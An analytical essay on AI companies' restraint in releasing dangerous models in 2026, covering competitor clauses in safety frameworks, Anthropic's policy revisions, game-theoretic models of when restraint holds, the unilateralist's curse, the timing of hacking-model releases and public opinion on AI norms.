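The table leaves out models that companies released on schedule when they should have waited, and models they withheld without telling anyone, so it can't show how often companies hold back. It is better evidence of how long they wait once they have publicly decided to. The voluntary waits of 2026 that have ended lasted weeks or a few months.

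The Google case is the only one in which a rival's public release clearly ended a company's restraint, and the danger in that case was mild. Anthropic and OpenAI both kept to the norm against selling an unfiltered hacking model for at least several months in 2026, though each could have gained customers by breaking it. That is the best evidence so far that a norm of restraint can work in this industry. But both companies could earn money from filtered versions, and from July they knew that the government might intervene.

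## What do companies' own policies say they will do if a rival releases first?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each restricted access to their hacking models while the other did the same, so neither had to show what it would do if its rival stopped. But several companies have stated in advance what they might do. They publish safety frameworks, which set out which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. Some frameworks make this restraint conditional by including a competitor clause, which lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival has weaker ones.

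The clauses rely on the idea of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. If criminals can already get help with an attack from one company's model, a second model that offers the same help may add little risk, even though the total risk is high. How much risk a model adds depends on the baseline. If a company uses its rivals' current models as the baseline, its standard drops whenever a rival becomes careless. A fixed baseline, such as a world without AI or the models of 2023, would prevent this.

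Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, found this last baseline, stated or implied, in at least six of the 13 frameworks that existed in October 2025: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*). Other industries rarely use it. European transport regulators, for example, require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so a competitor's worse safety record would be unlikely to persuade them to relax their rules.

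### What each clause allows

OpenAI sets the strictest conditions for adjusting its safeguards in response to a rival. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) allows this if another developer reaches a "High" or "Critical" level of a dangerous capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

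Anthropic's clause, which applied from October 2024 to February 2026, was looser. A rival only had to be "on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, so Anthropic could have acted on a forecast. The company promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government for regulation, but not to stay safer than the rival.

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It deleted that sentence in September but kept the idea for the security measures that protect a model's weights from theft. It may adjust those measures if its model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security.

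Meta's version is the hardest to notice because it is part of how the company defines its critical threshold. A model reaches that threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur "without this particular model". If a rival has already released an equally capable model, Meta's model may never count as critical. Meta would then have no safeguards to lower and no change to announce. However, Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. Microsoft and Amazon measure what a model adds to the tools people already have, and Microsoft explicitly counts open-weight models among those tools.

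Companies revise these policies often. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, so the framework's clause probably still applied in December. The Google DeepMind and Meta clauses are as they stood in October 2025, and either company may have changed its wording since. Anthropic has replaced its clause.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

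Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The only exception was for an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with government authorities.

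The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), from October 2024, still opened by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, but it widened the exception. A rival no longer had to be on the verge of causing a catastrophe, only to pose "a serious risk for the world" by passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic also no longer had to consult the government first.

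Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this exception was in a footnote and made all of the policy's commitments conditional in principle. Many readers still thought the pause was a binding promise, and Anthropic did not correct them.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans include keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and setting public but non-binding safety goals. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now only an industry-wide recommendation, and Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following those recommendations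 on its own.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Tests had often failed to show whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to convince others of the danger. The US government had become less interested in safety rules. And a single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place. RAND had concluded that protection against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require government help.

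Anthropic changed the starting point for future safeguards without weakening any it already had. Under the old policy, it started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Under the new one, it starts from weaker safeguards and adopts stronger ones if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. So if Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, it now keeps the weaker safeguards, whereas the old policy would have kept the stronger ones.

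Version 3.0 also removed the earlier references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had never made a formal category. This helps explain why the policy did not require the company to withhold Mythos Preview six weeks later.

### A missing case in Appendix A

Anthropic's current promises about rivals are in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). That version is from July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The first two promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that pass its threshold for automating AI research. A model would pass if it could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. The last row of the table describes a situation that the appendix does not cover.

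| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall level of protection, and to delay until it can |
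| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor has a highly capable model with weak safeguards | Nothing specific |

A rival that releases a dangerous model first could end both of Anthropic's promises to delay. The first lapses as soon as a competitor catches up. The second applies only if all such competitors are careful, so a single careless one cancels it. Anthropic added in April that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but that leaves the decision entirely to the company.

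Other parts of the policy still apply in that case. Anthropic must keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse. If it considers the industry's total risk high but justifies continuing partly on the grounds that it adds little to that risk, it must explain publicly how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the risk report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. These rules make the decision more visible and involve more people in it, but they set no minimum safeguards against other dangers, such as hacking.

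The appendix may already matter. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold for automated research, basing this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model did not seem to meet the threshold. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had passed the threshold by mid-July, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of that time was low.

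Anthropic was still working out the implications when it filed the statement. It would probably struggle to show that it has a clear lead, since OpenAI soon matched its hacking ability. It would also struggle to show that every competitor has strong safety measures. If so, neither of its promises to delay applies. Amodei described the steps Anthropic announced later that month as voluntary and unilateral. As with Mythos, the company held back more than its written policy seems to have required.

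### The case for matching a rival

Anthropic gives two reasons for making restraint conditional. First, the total risk depends on all developers, so if one company pauses while others continue, people can still get the dangerous capability elsewhere. Second, a careful company that pauses would fall behind. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest of the industry.

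When people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best for the leading company, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

This is a stronger reason to stay near the front than to lower safeguards. Amodei believes the method still works somewhat for a company that is not in the lead, so falling behind would reduce Anthropic's influence without ending it. If rivals copy a leading company's good practices, they may also copy its decision to abandon them.

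The argument also depends on how burdensome a safeguard is. A company could lose its lead through a long pause, but Anthropic reported that it had been able to introduce its protections against chemical and biological misuse on its own, at reasonable cost. The fear of losing influence therefore justifies an exception for the most burdensome measures, such as a pause or security against hostile states, but hardly for ordinary filters. OpenAI's clause does not distinguish between these kinds of safeguards.

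### Why a rival's lapse is a poor guide

To use a competitor clause responsibly, a company must show that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do any of this reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not be certain whether its own model had passed the relevant threshold. Companies also keep some safeguards secret, and competitive pressure gives them a reason to overrate their own safeguards and underrate their rivals'.

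An open-weight model is easier to assess because anyone can download and test it, but a rival's release of one would also make the clause more permissive. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so almost any filter on OpenAI's own model would count as "more protective". The main constraint would then be the requirement not to increase overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement.

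The claim that a second unsafe model adds little risk depends mainly on whether people who want to misuse AI switch to the first one. They may not know which model has the weakest safeguards, or may find it hard to use. They may also get more help from both models together than from either alone. A second model more clearly adds to the risk of accidents. People who get harmful health advice from a chatbot did not go looking for an unsafe one, so the harm grows with the number of people who use a poorly protected model. The risk of losing control of an AI system also adds up: if one model carries a 1 percent chance of this, two independent models carry almost 2 percent.

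### Three companies, one after another

Suppose companies A, B and C all have filters that block 95 percent of attempts at misuse. A then releases a model whose filters block only 60 percent. B invokes a clause like OpenAI's and weakens its filters to block 65 percent, slightly more than A's. C compares itself with B and also drops to 65 percent. The average block rate across the three companies has fallen from 95 to about 63 percent, although only A set out to lower the standard.

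How much harm B and C add depends on how many of their would-be misusers had already switched to A:

| Stage | Successful attempts if nobody switches | If half switch to A | If all switch to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three block 95% | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| A drops to 60% | 500 | 850 | 1,200 |
| B drops to 65% | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| C drops to 65% | 1,100 | 1,150 | 1,200 |

If everyone switches, the companies' argument is right, because B and C add nothing to the harm. If nobody switches, B and C together add 600 successful attempts, more than the 350 that A added by breaking the norm. The first column, where nobody switches, is realistic for accidents. Determined attackers are probably closer to the last column, where everyone switches, but a company would need good evidence of that before it lowered its filters.

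OpenAI's rule that its safeguards must stay above the rival's slows the decline but doesn't stop it. If A cuts its filters again to regain its advantage, B can follow again. The decline can also start without a careless company. If every company regards a 10 percent increase in total risk as too small to matter, eight such increases in a row will more than double the risk. Williams and colleagues warn of both a sudden race to the bottom and a slow buildup of small increases in risk. The slow buildup may be harder to stop, since no single step would look like a breach.

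### Is an honest exception better than a broken promise?

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to Anthropic's rewrite but came to support it on balance. They see three options for Anthropic if it failed to develop the required safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would give it a reason to claim that its marginal risk was small even if it wasn't. Or it could admit in advance that it would probably not pause alone, and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third because they already thought a pause unlikely.

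The old promise also discouraged Anthropic from being honest about capabilities, since concluding that it had passed a threshold could mean very costly safeguards or a pause. In its November statement, the company said it had met its most serious threshold while its newest model still seemed to fall short, which is some evidence that the new policy removed this problem. But the statement was in a document for investors, and companies selling shares have legal reasons to disclose such things.

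A promise to pause can be useful even if the company might break it. Anthropic says its old policy led it to develop better filters, because staff had to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. Breaking the promise would also have drawn public attention and perhaps a response from regulators. There will probably be less alarm if the company instead publishes a report that discloses high risk and explains why it is going ahead. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and they may now drop their own promises to pause without publishing reports like Anthropic's new ones.

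An honest conditional promise is more useful than a false unconditional one for predicting what a company will do. It is less clearly better for the norm, because each company that announces an exception gives the others a reason to expect that restraint will end. The best compromise is probably to make few unconditional promises and keep them. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

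### Has anyone used a clause?

No company appears to have publicly invoked its competitor clause by early December 2026. OpenAI would have to announce doing so, so its silence is evidence that it hasn't. Meta's silence is much weaker evidence, because under its definition a model might not count as critical. Anthropic wrote in February, and again in July, that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen.

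Companies can use the same reasoning without invoking a clause. In June, Anthropic used its rivals' models as the baseline when it defended Fable 5's filters, though it was not asking to lower its safeguards.

A company that can change its policy also has little need for an exception in it. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. In May 2025 it narrowed one security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, eight days before it announced that it was applying that standard for the first time. It argued that the dangers in question were more likely to come from users who got around the filters than from stolen models. That may well be right, and no rival's release had forced the change. Anthropic also removed the pause by revising the policy, before it ever had to choose between pausing and using its exception.

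## When does restraint survive competition?

Even without a competitor clause, a company will probably follow a rival's release whenever it would lose more by holding back than from the consequences of releasing. A simple model shows how large those consequences must be to prevent this.

Two developers each have a finished model with the same dangerous capability and must decide whether to release it. If only one releases, it gains G, in extra sales and a lead over its rival, while the rival loses L, in customers, staff and investment. Any developer that releases also incurs a penalty P, from reputational damage, legal sanctions or a guilty conscience. If both release, neither gains an advantage, but both incur P.

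| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 0 | −L |
| Developer releases | G − P | −P |

If the rival holds back, the developer gets 0 by doing the same and G − P by releasing. Holding back is therefore its best reply if P is at least G. If the rival releases, the developer loses L by holding back and P by following, so holding back is its best reply only if P is at least L. Suppose that G is 4 and L is 6, in any unit that covers both money and reputation:

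| Penalty | Best reply to a rival that holds back | Best reply to a rival that releases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = 1 | Release (3 against 0) | Release (−1 against −6) | No restraint |
| P = 5 | Hold back (0 against −1) | Release (−5 against −6) | Conditional restraint |
| P = 7 | Hold back (0 against −3) | Hold back (−6 against −7) | Robust restraint |

With a penalty of 1, both developers release and get −1, although both would have got 0 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a penalty of 5, each developer wants to do whatever the other does, which makes the game a stag hunt. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* explains that both players in a stag hunt prefer to cooperate, and will do so if each is assured that the other will too.

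Penalties of 5 and 7 produce the same behaviour while both developers hold back, so the months in 2026 when Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted their hacking models are consistent with either penalty.

### How much trust conditional restraint needs

A developer usually has to guess what its rival will do. If the rival releases with probability q, holding back costs qL on average, and releasing brings (1 − q)G − P. Holding back is at least as good when

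P ≥ (1 − q)G + qL.

With a penalty of 5, a developer holds back as long as it thinks a rival is less than 50 percent likely to release. With a penalty of 4.5 the limit is 25 percent, and with 5.5 it is 75 percent. Even a false rumour that a rival plans to release could therefore end restraint.

L being larger than G also matters here. If G were 6 and L were 4, a penalty of 5 would lead one developer to release and the other to stay out, because the second would lose only 4 by holding back but face a penalty of 5 for following. Science is sometimes like this, because whoever is first gets the credit and a follower gets little. That may help explain why nobody is known to have followed He Jiankui. AI companies probably lose more by falling behind, as Google stood to do after ChatGPT came out.

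Assuming that both developers face the same penalty is probably too favourable to restraint. Critics tend to blame whoever went first, and a follower can argue that it adds little to the existing risk, which is the reasoning behind competitor clauses. If the first developer to release faces a penalty of 7 but a follower faces only 5, restraint that looked robust depends on the other developer also holding back.

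But developers face a similar decision with every new generation of models. Suppose each holds back until the other releases, and after that always releases. With a penalty of 1, a developer that releases first gains 3 once and then loses 1 at every later decision. The later losses outweigh the gain if each decision matters at least three quarters as much as the one before. Facing the decision repeatedly can therefore sustain restraint where the penalty alone would not, but only among companies that expect to compete for years.

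*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses the related problem of how the US government could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Such a promise is credible only if the government would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Patell and Guest doubt that a damaged reputation would be enough of a loss when the gains are enormous, and they point out that sums that seem large today could look trivial after rapid economic growth. A penalty that restrains an AI company now could likewise become too small to do so as its models become more valuable.

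### The most optimistic developer decides

Each additional developer makes a release more likely. If each independently has a 10 percent chance of releasing a given capability, the probability that at least one of N developers releases it is 1 − 0.9ᴺ, which is 19 percent for two developers and 47 percent for six. The effect of the first release depends on the penalty. If restraint is conditional, that release can set off all the others, but if restraint is robust, the violator remains the only one to release.

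Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this problem arises even when everyone means well. They imagine several agents who would each act only if acting benefited everyone. None knows the true benefit, so each relies on an estimate. Some estimates are too high and others too low, and the agent with the highest estimate acts. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse.

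Suppose a release would do one unit of harm, and developers' estimates vary around the truth with a standard deviation of one unit. Each developer then has about a 16 percent chance of mistaking the release for a benefit. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50 percent with four developers and 65 percent with six, even though their average estimate would probably be right.

One of the paper's examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept the secret. The staff of The Progressive, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced together how the bomb worked and published it.

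A developer that knows about the unilateralist's curse should require more than a slightly favourable estimate before deploying. In one version of the model, four agents do best if each acts only when its estimate of the action's value exceeds zero by one standard deviation of the error. Developers could also pool their information or vote. Bostrom and colleagues cite the biologists' pause of 1974 as an example of a group deciding together.

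One objection is that people who defied their peers have often done good. Bostrom and his co-authors mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, and reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures. The objection has some force for AI too, because developers can exaggerate a danger. The two graduates put a copy of GPT-2 online in 2019 despite OpenAI's caution, and no serious harm seems to have followed.

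The figures of 47 and 65 percent assume that developers decide independently, which they don't. They read the same research, use some of the same outside testers and face similar pressure from investors. If all six always made the same decision, the chance of at least one release would be 10 percent. In a less extreme case, the pressure to release is intense a tenth of the time, and each developer then has a 55 percent chance of releasing, compared with 5 percent at other times. Each developer's overall chance is still 10 percent, but the chance that at least one of the six releases falls from 47 to 34 percent. Releases also cluster, with about three of the six developers releasing, on average, when the pressure is intense.

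Imitation makes the clusters larger because it makes each later release more likely, though it doesn't affect the chance of a first one. For AI companies, the calculation that assumes independence therefore probably overstates how often somebody breaks the norm and understates how many others follow.

### What a delay is worth if a rival follows anyway

A developer may be convinced that someone else will release the capability within months even if it holds back. In that case, holding back only delays the spread, and the value of the delay depends on who would otherwise have used the model.

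*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a developer's choice between publishing a model's weights and withholding them. Withholding delays only the people who have no other way to get a similar capability. A foreign intelligence service might steal the weights or use another country's model, while volunteers who maintain a small piece of open-source software may have no alternative. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders, withholding leaves the defenders at a disadvantage.

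The model compares four policies:

- The developer keeps the model on its own computers and controls access.
- Selected defenders get early access, and the developer publishes the weights later.
- The developer publishes the weights at once, with safeguards.
- The developer publishes the weights at once, with minimal restrictions.

Commey assumes that skilled attackers and defenders find substitutes independently and at constant average rates. Skilled attackers can strip the safeguards from published weights, but safeguards still deter some casual misusers. Commey also counts a one-time harm from publishing the weights, because nobody can recall them. He ranks the policies by their benefits and harms to society, not by the developer's profit.

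In the main example, skilled attackers need just over a year on average to find a substitute, and defenders need about 1.4 years. After a year of withholding, 39 percent of these attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would still lack the capability. Publishing it at that point would help defenders more than skilled attackers if it were equally useful to both, but it would also help casual misusers, most of whom would otherwise have had no substitute.

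Early access protects people only if defenders finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute and before the general release. In Commey's example, defenders given early access need about five months on average to finish. The chance that a given defender finishes in time is 32 percent with a two-month head start and 60 percent with six months. It never exceeds 72 percent, however long the developer delays the general release, because some attackers find a substitute first.

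Early access was best in the main example, narrowly ahead of publishing at once with safeguards. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent of them, early access in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. These shares don't measure how often each policy would be right in reality, because Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanisms rather than estimating them from data. Controlled access was best only 7.7 percent of the time when the inputs varied over a narrower range, and 32.3 percent of the time when they varied over a wider one. Commey also assumes throughout that publishing brings more everyday benefits than controlled access, and varies only how much more.

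In this model, the success of controlled access depends more on how many people would misuse an AI system only if it were easy to get than on how quickly skilled attackers find substitutes. Controlled access won 2.5 percent of the cases with the least casual misuse of this kind and 38.2 percent of those with the most. It won 25.3 percent of the cases where skilled attackers were slowest to find substitutes and 12.9 percent of those where they were fastest. The common argument for release, that serious attackers will get the capability anyway, concerns the less influential of these two inputs.

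Commey's model is less informative about Anthropic's decision in 2026, because it counts any AI that runs on the company's own computers as controlled access, whether 50 partners or the whole public can use it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) instead studies the timing of a general release. In its game, a developer decides how many weeks defenders get a new model before attackers do. Defenders then race to repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. Defenders need longer because they must find a flaw, write, test and ship a repair, and wait for users to install it, while attackers only need a working exploit.

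If attackers and defenders receive each better model at the same time, attackers benefit more. The frequency of attacks in the game rises from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview. The best policy for Mythos Preview is to give defenders a 24-week head start, which brings the frequency back down to 0.27.

The 168-day figure is very uncertain. It assumes two software flaws, and with only one, the best head start was 84 days. The success rates came from a panel of five AI-simulated experts, and the researchers chose the cost of delay themselves. There is better evidence that defenders can use a head start. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws before the public release.

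The game also has no rival developer, so attackers have only the older model until the head start ends. In reality, a rival's unfiltered release would end it early. If OpenAI had sold its hacking model to everyone when it caught up, Anthropic's partners would have had a head start of 76 days instead of 168. Open-weight models also limit the head start. In July 2026, according to Commey, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the best of them performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months in 2025.

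Even a 76-day delay would have been useful, since defenders can repair many flaws in that time. Withholding can therefore still be worthwhile when a rival is expected to release. But the benefit goes to everyone who uses the repaired software, while the developer gives up what it would have gained by deploying. In the two-developer model, this benefit affects the developer's decision only if its conscience, the law or its customers make the benefit part of the penalty.

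### Is there a race in the first place?

Developers who expect a race are more likely to start one. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes this argument about countries competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. It begins with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing assume, in which a country's payoff is 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races.

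They then reduce the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because haste makes catastrophes such as nuclear war or a loss of control over AI more likely. They also reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a rival might steal the winner's model or soon catch up, so winning may not bring domination. Racing alone is then worth no more than mutual restraint.

These changes do not make restraint the better choice. With the new numbers, a country still never does worse by racing than by holding back, and it does better by racing if its rival races (1 instead of 0). The argument therefore also depends on one country's restraint making its rival less likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing convinces a rival that it must race too, and that countries can use agreements or deterrence to hold each other back. They take no position on what a country should do if its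 rival is certain to race.

They also deny that a race had begun by 2025. Governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight. In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still thought that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Two of the three authors are the same, so this is hardly independent support. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* by calling the situation a trust dilemma, in which cooperation is the better strategy.

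In other models, restraint is less likely to survive. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that in a one-off game between the United States and China, cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but both countries would choose sabotage. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even the prospect of a catastrophe would not stop a race already under way. Both sides would suffer the catastrophe whoever caused it, so the harm appears in the payoff of every option and cancels out.

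Tan contrasts this with *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which finds that cooperation can be stable if the expected cost of a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. The two-developer model suggests why the results differ. In the case with a penalty of 1, if the first release also does 5 units of harm to both developers, going first brings 4 − 1 − 5 = −2, so each developer holds back as long as the other does. Once one has released, the harm is done, and the other gets −11 by holding back and −6 by following, so it follows. A shared danger can therefore create restraint, but the restraint isn't robust because it lasts only until one developer releases.

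Tan's remedies would also work in the two-developer model. Making a developer liable for the damage raises P, and sharing the winner's profits reduces both G and L. But Tan assumes that the winner takes almost everything, which is more plausible for AGI than for a hacking model that a rival can match within weeks.

AI companies are more clearly racing than governments are. OpenAI and Anthropic release competing models within weeks of each other. But the argument about influence may apply even better to companies, because there are few leading companies and they watch each other closely. When a company justifies a release by predicting that its rivals will release, it gives them the same reason to go ahead and so makes their releases more likely.

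### Bombs, gas and models compared

| | Nuclear use | Chemical use | AI release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the forbidden act | Very clear | Clear for nerve gas, less so for chlorine and tear gas | Unclear |
| Visibility | Unmistakable | Often deniable | Obvious if public, hidden if internal |
| Retaliation | Devastating, if the victim or an ally has nuclear weapons | In kind, if the victim has gas | A rival can only release its own model |
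| Gain from breaking the norm | Large only in rare crises | Mostly against people without protection | Constant, but smaller if filtered versions sell |
| Number of actors | Nine states | Many states and some armed groups | A few companies at first, many more within a year |
| Reversibility | None | None for the victims | High for closed models, none for open weights |

AI does worst on clarity. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors can look for the steps that only a bomb requires. AI has no such dividing line, because a model that helps chemists design a drug may also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Even chemical weapons have a clearer boundary, despite disputes over tear gas. A norm against one measurable ability, such as breaking into a standard test network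 unaided, would be easier to follow than one against "dangerous" models.

People often underestimate how visible AI deployment is. Everyone can see a public release on the day it happens, whereas investigators may need months to prove a chlorine attack. Internal deployment is hidden, however. Rendall and colleagues also note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise.

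Because AI companies do not retaliate against each other as armies do, they lack the fear that helped keep gas off European battlefields in the Second World War, but they also avoid the reprisals that spread the bombing of cities in 1940. A company whose rival releases a dangerous model may want to do the same for commercial reasons, but it is not under attack, so it has time to check what happened.

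The gain from breaking the norm (G) is the most serious problem for AI. Leaders considered using nuclear weapons only in a few crises, while AI companies have to make their models widely available to be profitable, as AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points out. But G includes only what a company earns beyond its sales of a safer version. Fable 5's filters redirected fewer than 5 percent of sessions, so Anthropic could sell most of what the model did without selling the hacking ability, whereas a state can't carry out most of a nuclear strike and leave out the dangerous part. G is therefore much smaller for a company that removes its filters than for one that would otherwise have nothing to sell, which favours the safeguards norm over the capability norm.

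When an AI capability is new, only one or two companies may have it, fewer than the nine states with nuclear weapons. Others then catch up, and each one makes a release more likely. A norm against deployment therefore has the best chance of holding in the first months after a capability appears, which is also when defenders most need time. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two, so an agreement among governments would not bind the developers unless it became national law.

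AI's clearest advantage is that a deployment can be reversed, as long as the developer keeps the weights. Anthropic cut off all access to Fable 5 on the day it received the government's order, whereas nobody can recall a bomb or a cloud of gas after it is released. The company could not undo any harm that users had already done, but it could prevent more. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is milder when somebody can undo the act, because others can then correct the most optimistic developer's mistake. Once a developer releases the weights openly, others can no longer do this, so restraint has to work before the release.

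## Who would punish an AI company that broke the norm?

In the two-developer model, a developer won't follow a rival's release unless the penalty for releasing at least equals the loss from holding back. The model takes that penalty as given, but in reality voters, customers, investors, employees or governments have to impose it, and it deters a company only if the company expects it.

### The public

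Some of the earliest evidence on how firmly the public holds a norm about AI comes from surveys on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. Carpenter found in 2013 that a majority of Americans opposed them. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) asked a similar question but told some respondents that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Among respondents who weren't told this, 48 percent opposed the weapons and 38 percent supported them. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary, just as support for nuclear strikes rises when more soldiers' lives are at stake.

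Carpenter (2016), in *How not to measure the public conscience*, objected that Horowitz had tested only arguments in favour of autonomous weapons. Nobody in the experiment read that the weapons might go out of control or kill civilians. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that some respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than others. He had left out versions in which the weapons were worse because he already knew that people opposed autonomous weapons and wanted to see how far that opposition went. This is a sensible way to test a norm, although opponents of the weapons would also make their case in a real debate.

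The evidence on what happens when a rival goes ahead is mixed. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes Horowitz as saying that moral qualms go away once adversaries are developing and deploying the weapons. In a 2018 poll of 2,000 internet users, Brookings found that support for using AI in warfare rose to 51 percent of men and 39 percent of women if adversaries were developing it. But Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in which it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target mattered more.

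*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports an experiment in which Americans read one of three short articles or none. One article urged the United States to stay ahead of China, and the other two warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. Only the warning that quoted Elon Musk clearly changed opinions. It lowered by 27 percent agreement that the country should invest more in military AI. The appeal to stay ahead had little effect, but everyone in the study, including those who read no article, had first read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore can't show how people would have answered if nobody had mentioned a rival.

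*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries, including the United States and China, to choose between sets of AI rules. On average, they preferred safety to innovation, and government authority to private authority. The sets varied in whether the rules were national or international, but not in whether a competitor was following them.

None of these experiments asked people to judge a company for releasing a particular dangerous capability. A direct test would resemble the Iran surveys. Some participants would read that a rival had already released an unfiltered hacking model and others that nobody had, and the described benefits of the company's own release would vary from group to group. Until someone runs such a test, we can only infer the public's reaction from answers to more general questions.

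Ordinary polls suggest that Americans want strict AI rules even if they make the country less competitive. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Many Americans do care about that lead: 43 percent told the Pew Research Center that it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI. But a national lead is abstract, and the voters did not have to imagine losing a tool they use every day.

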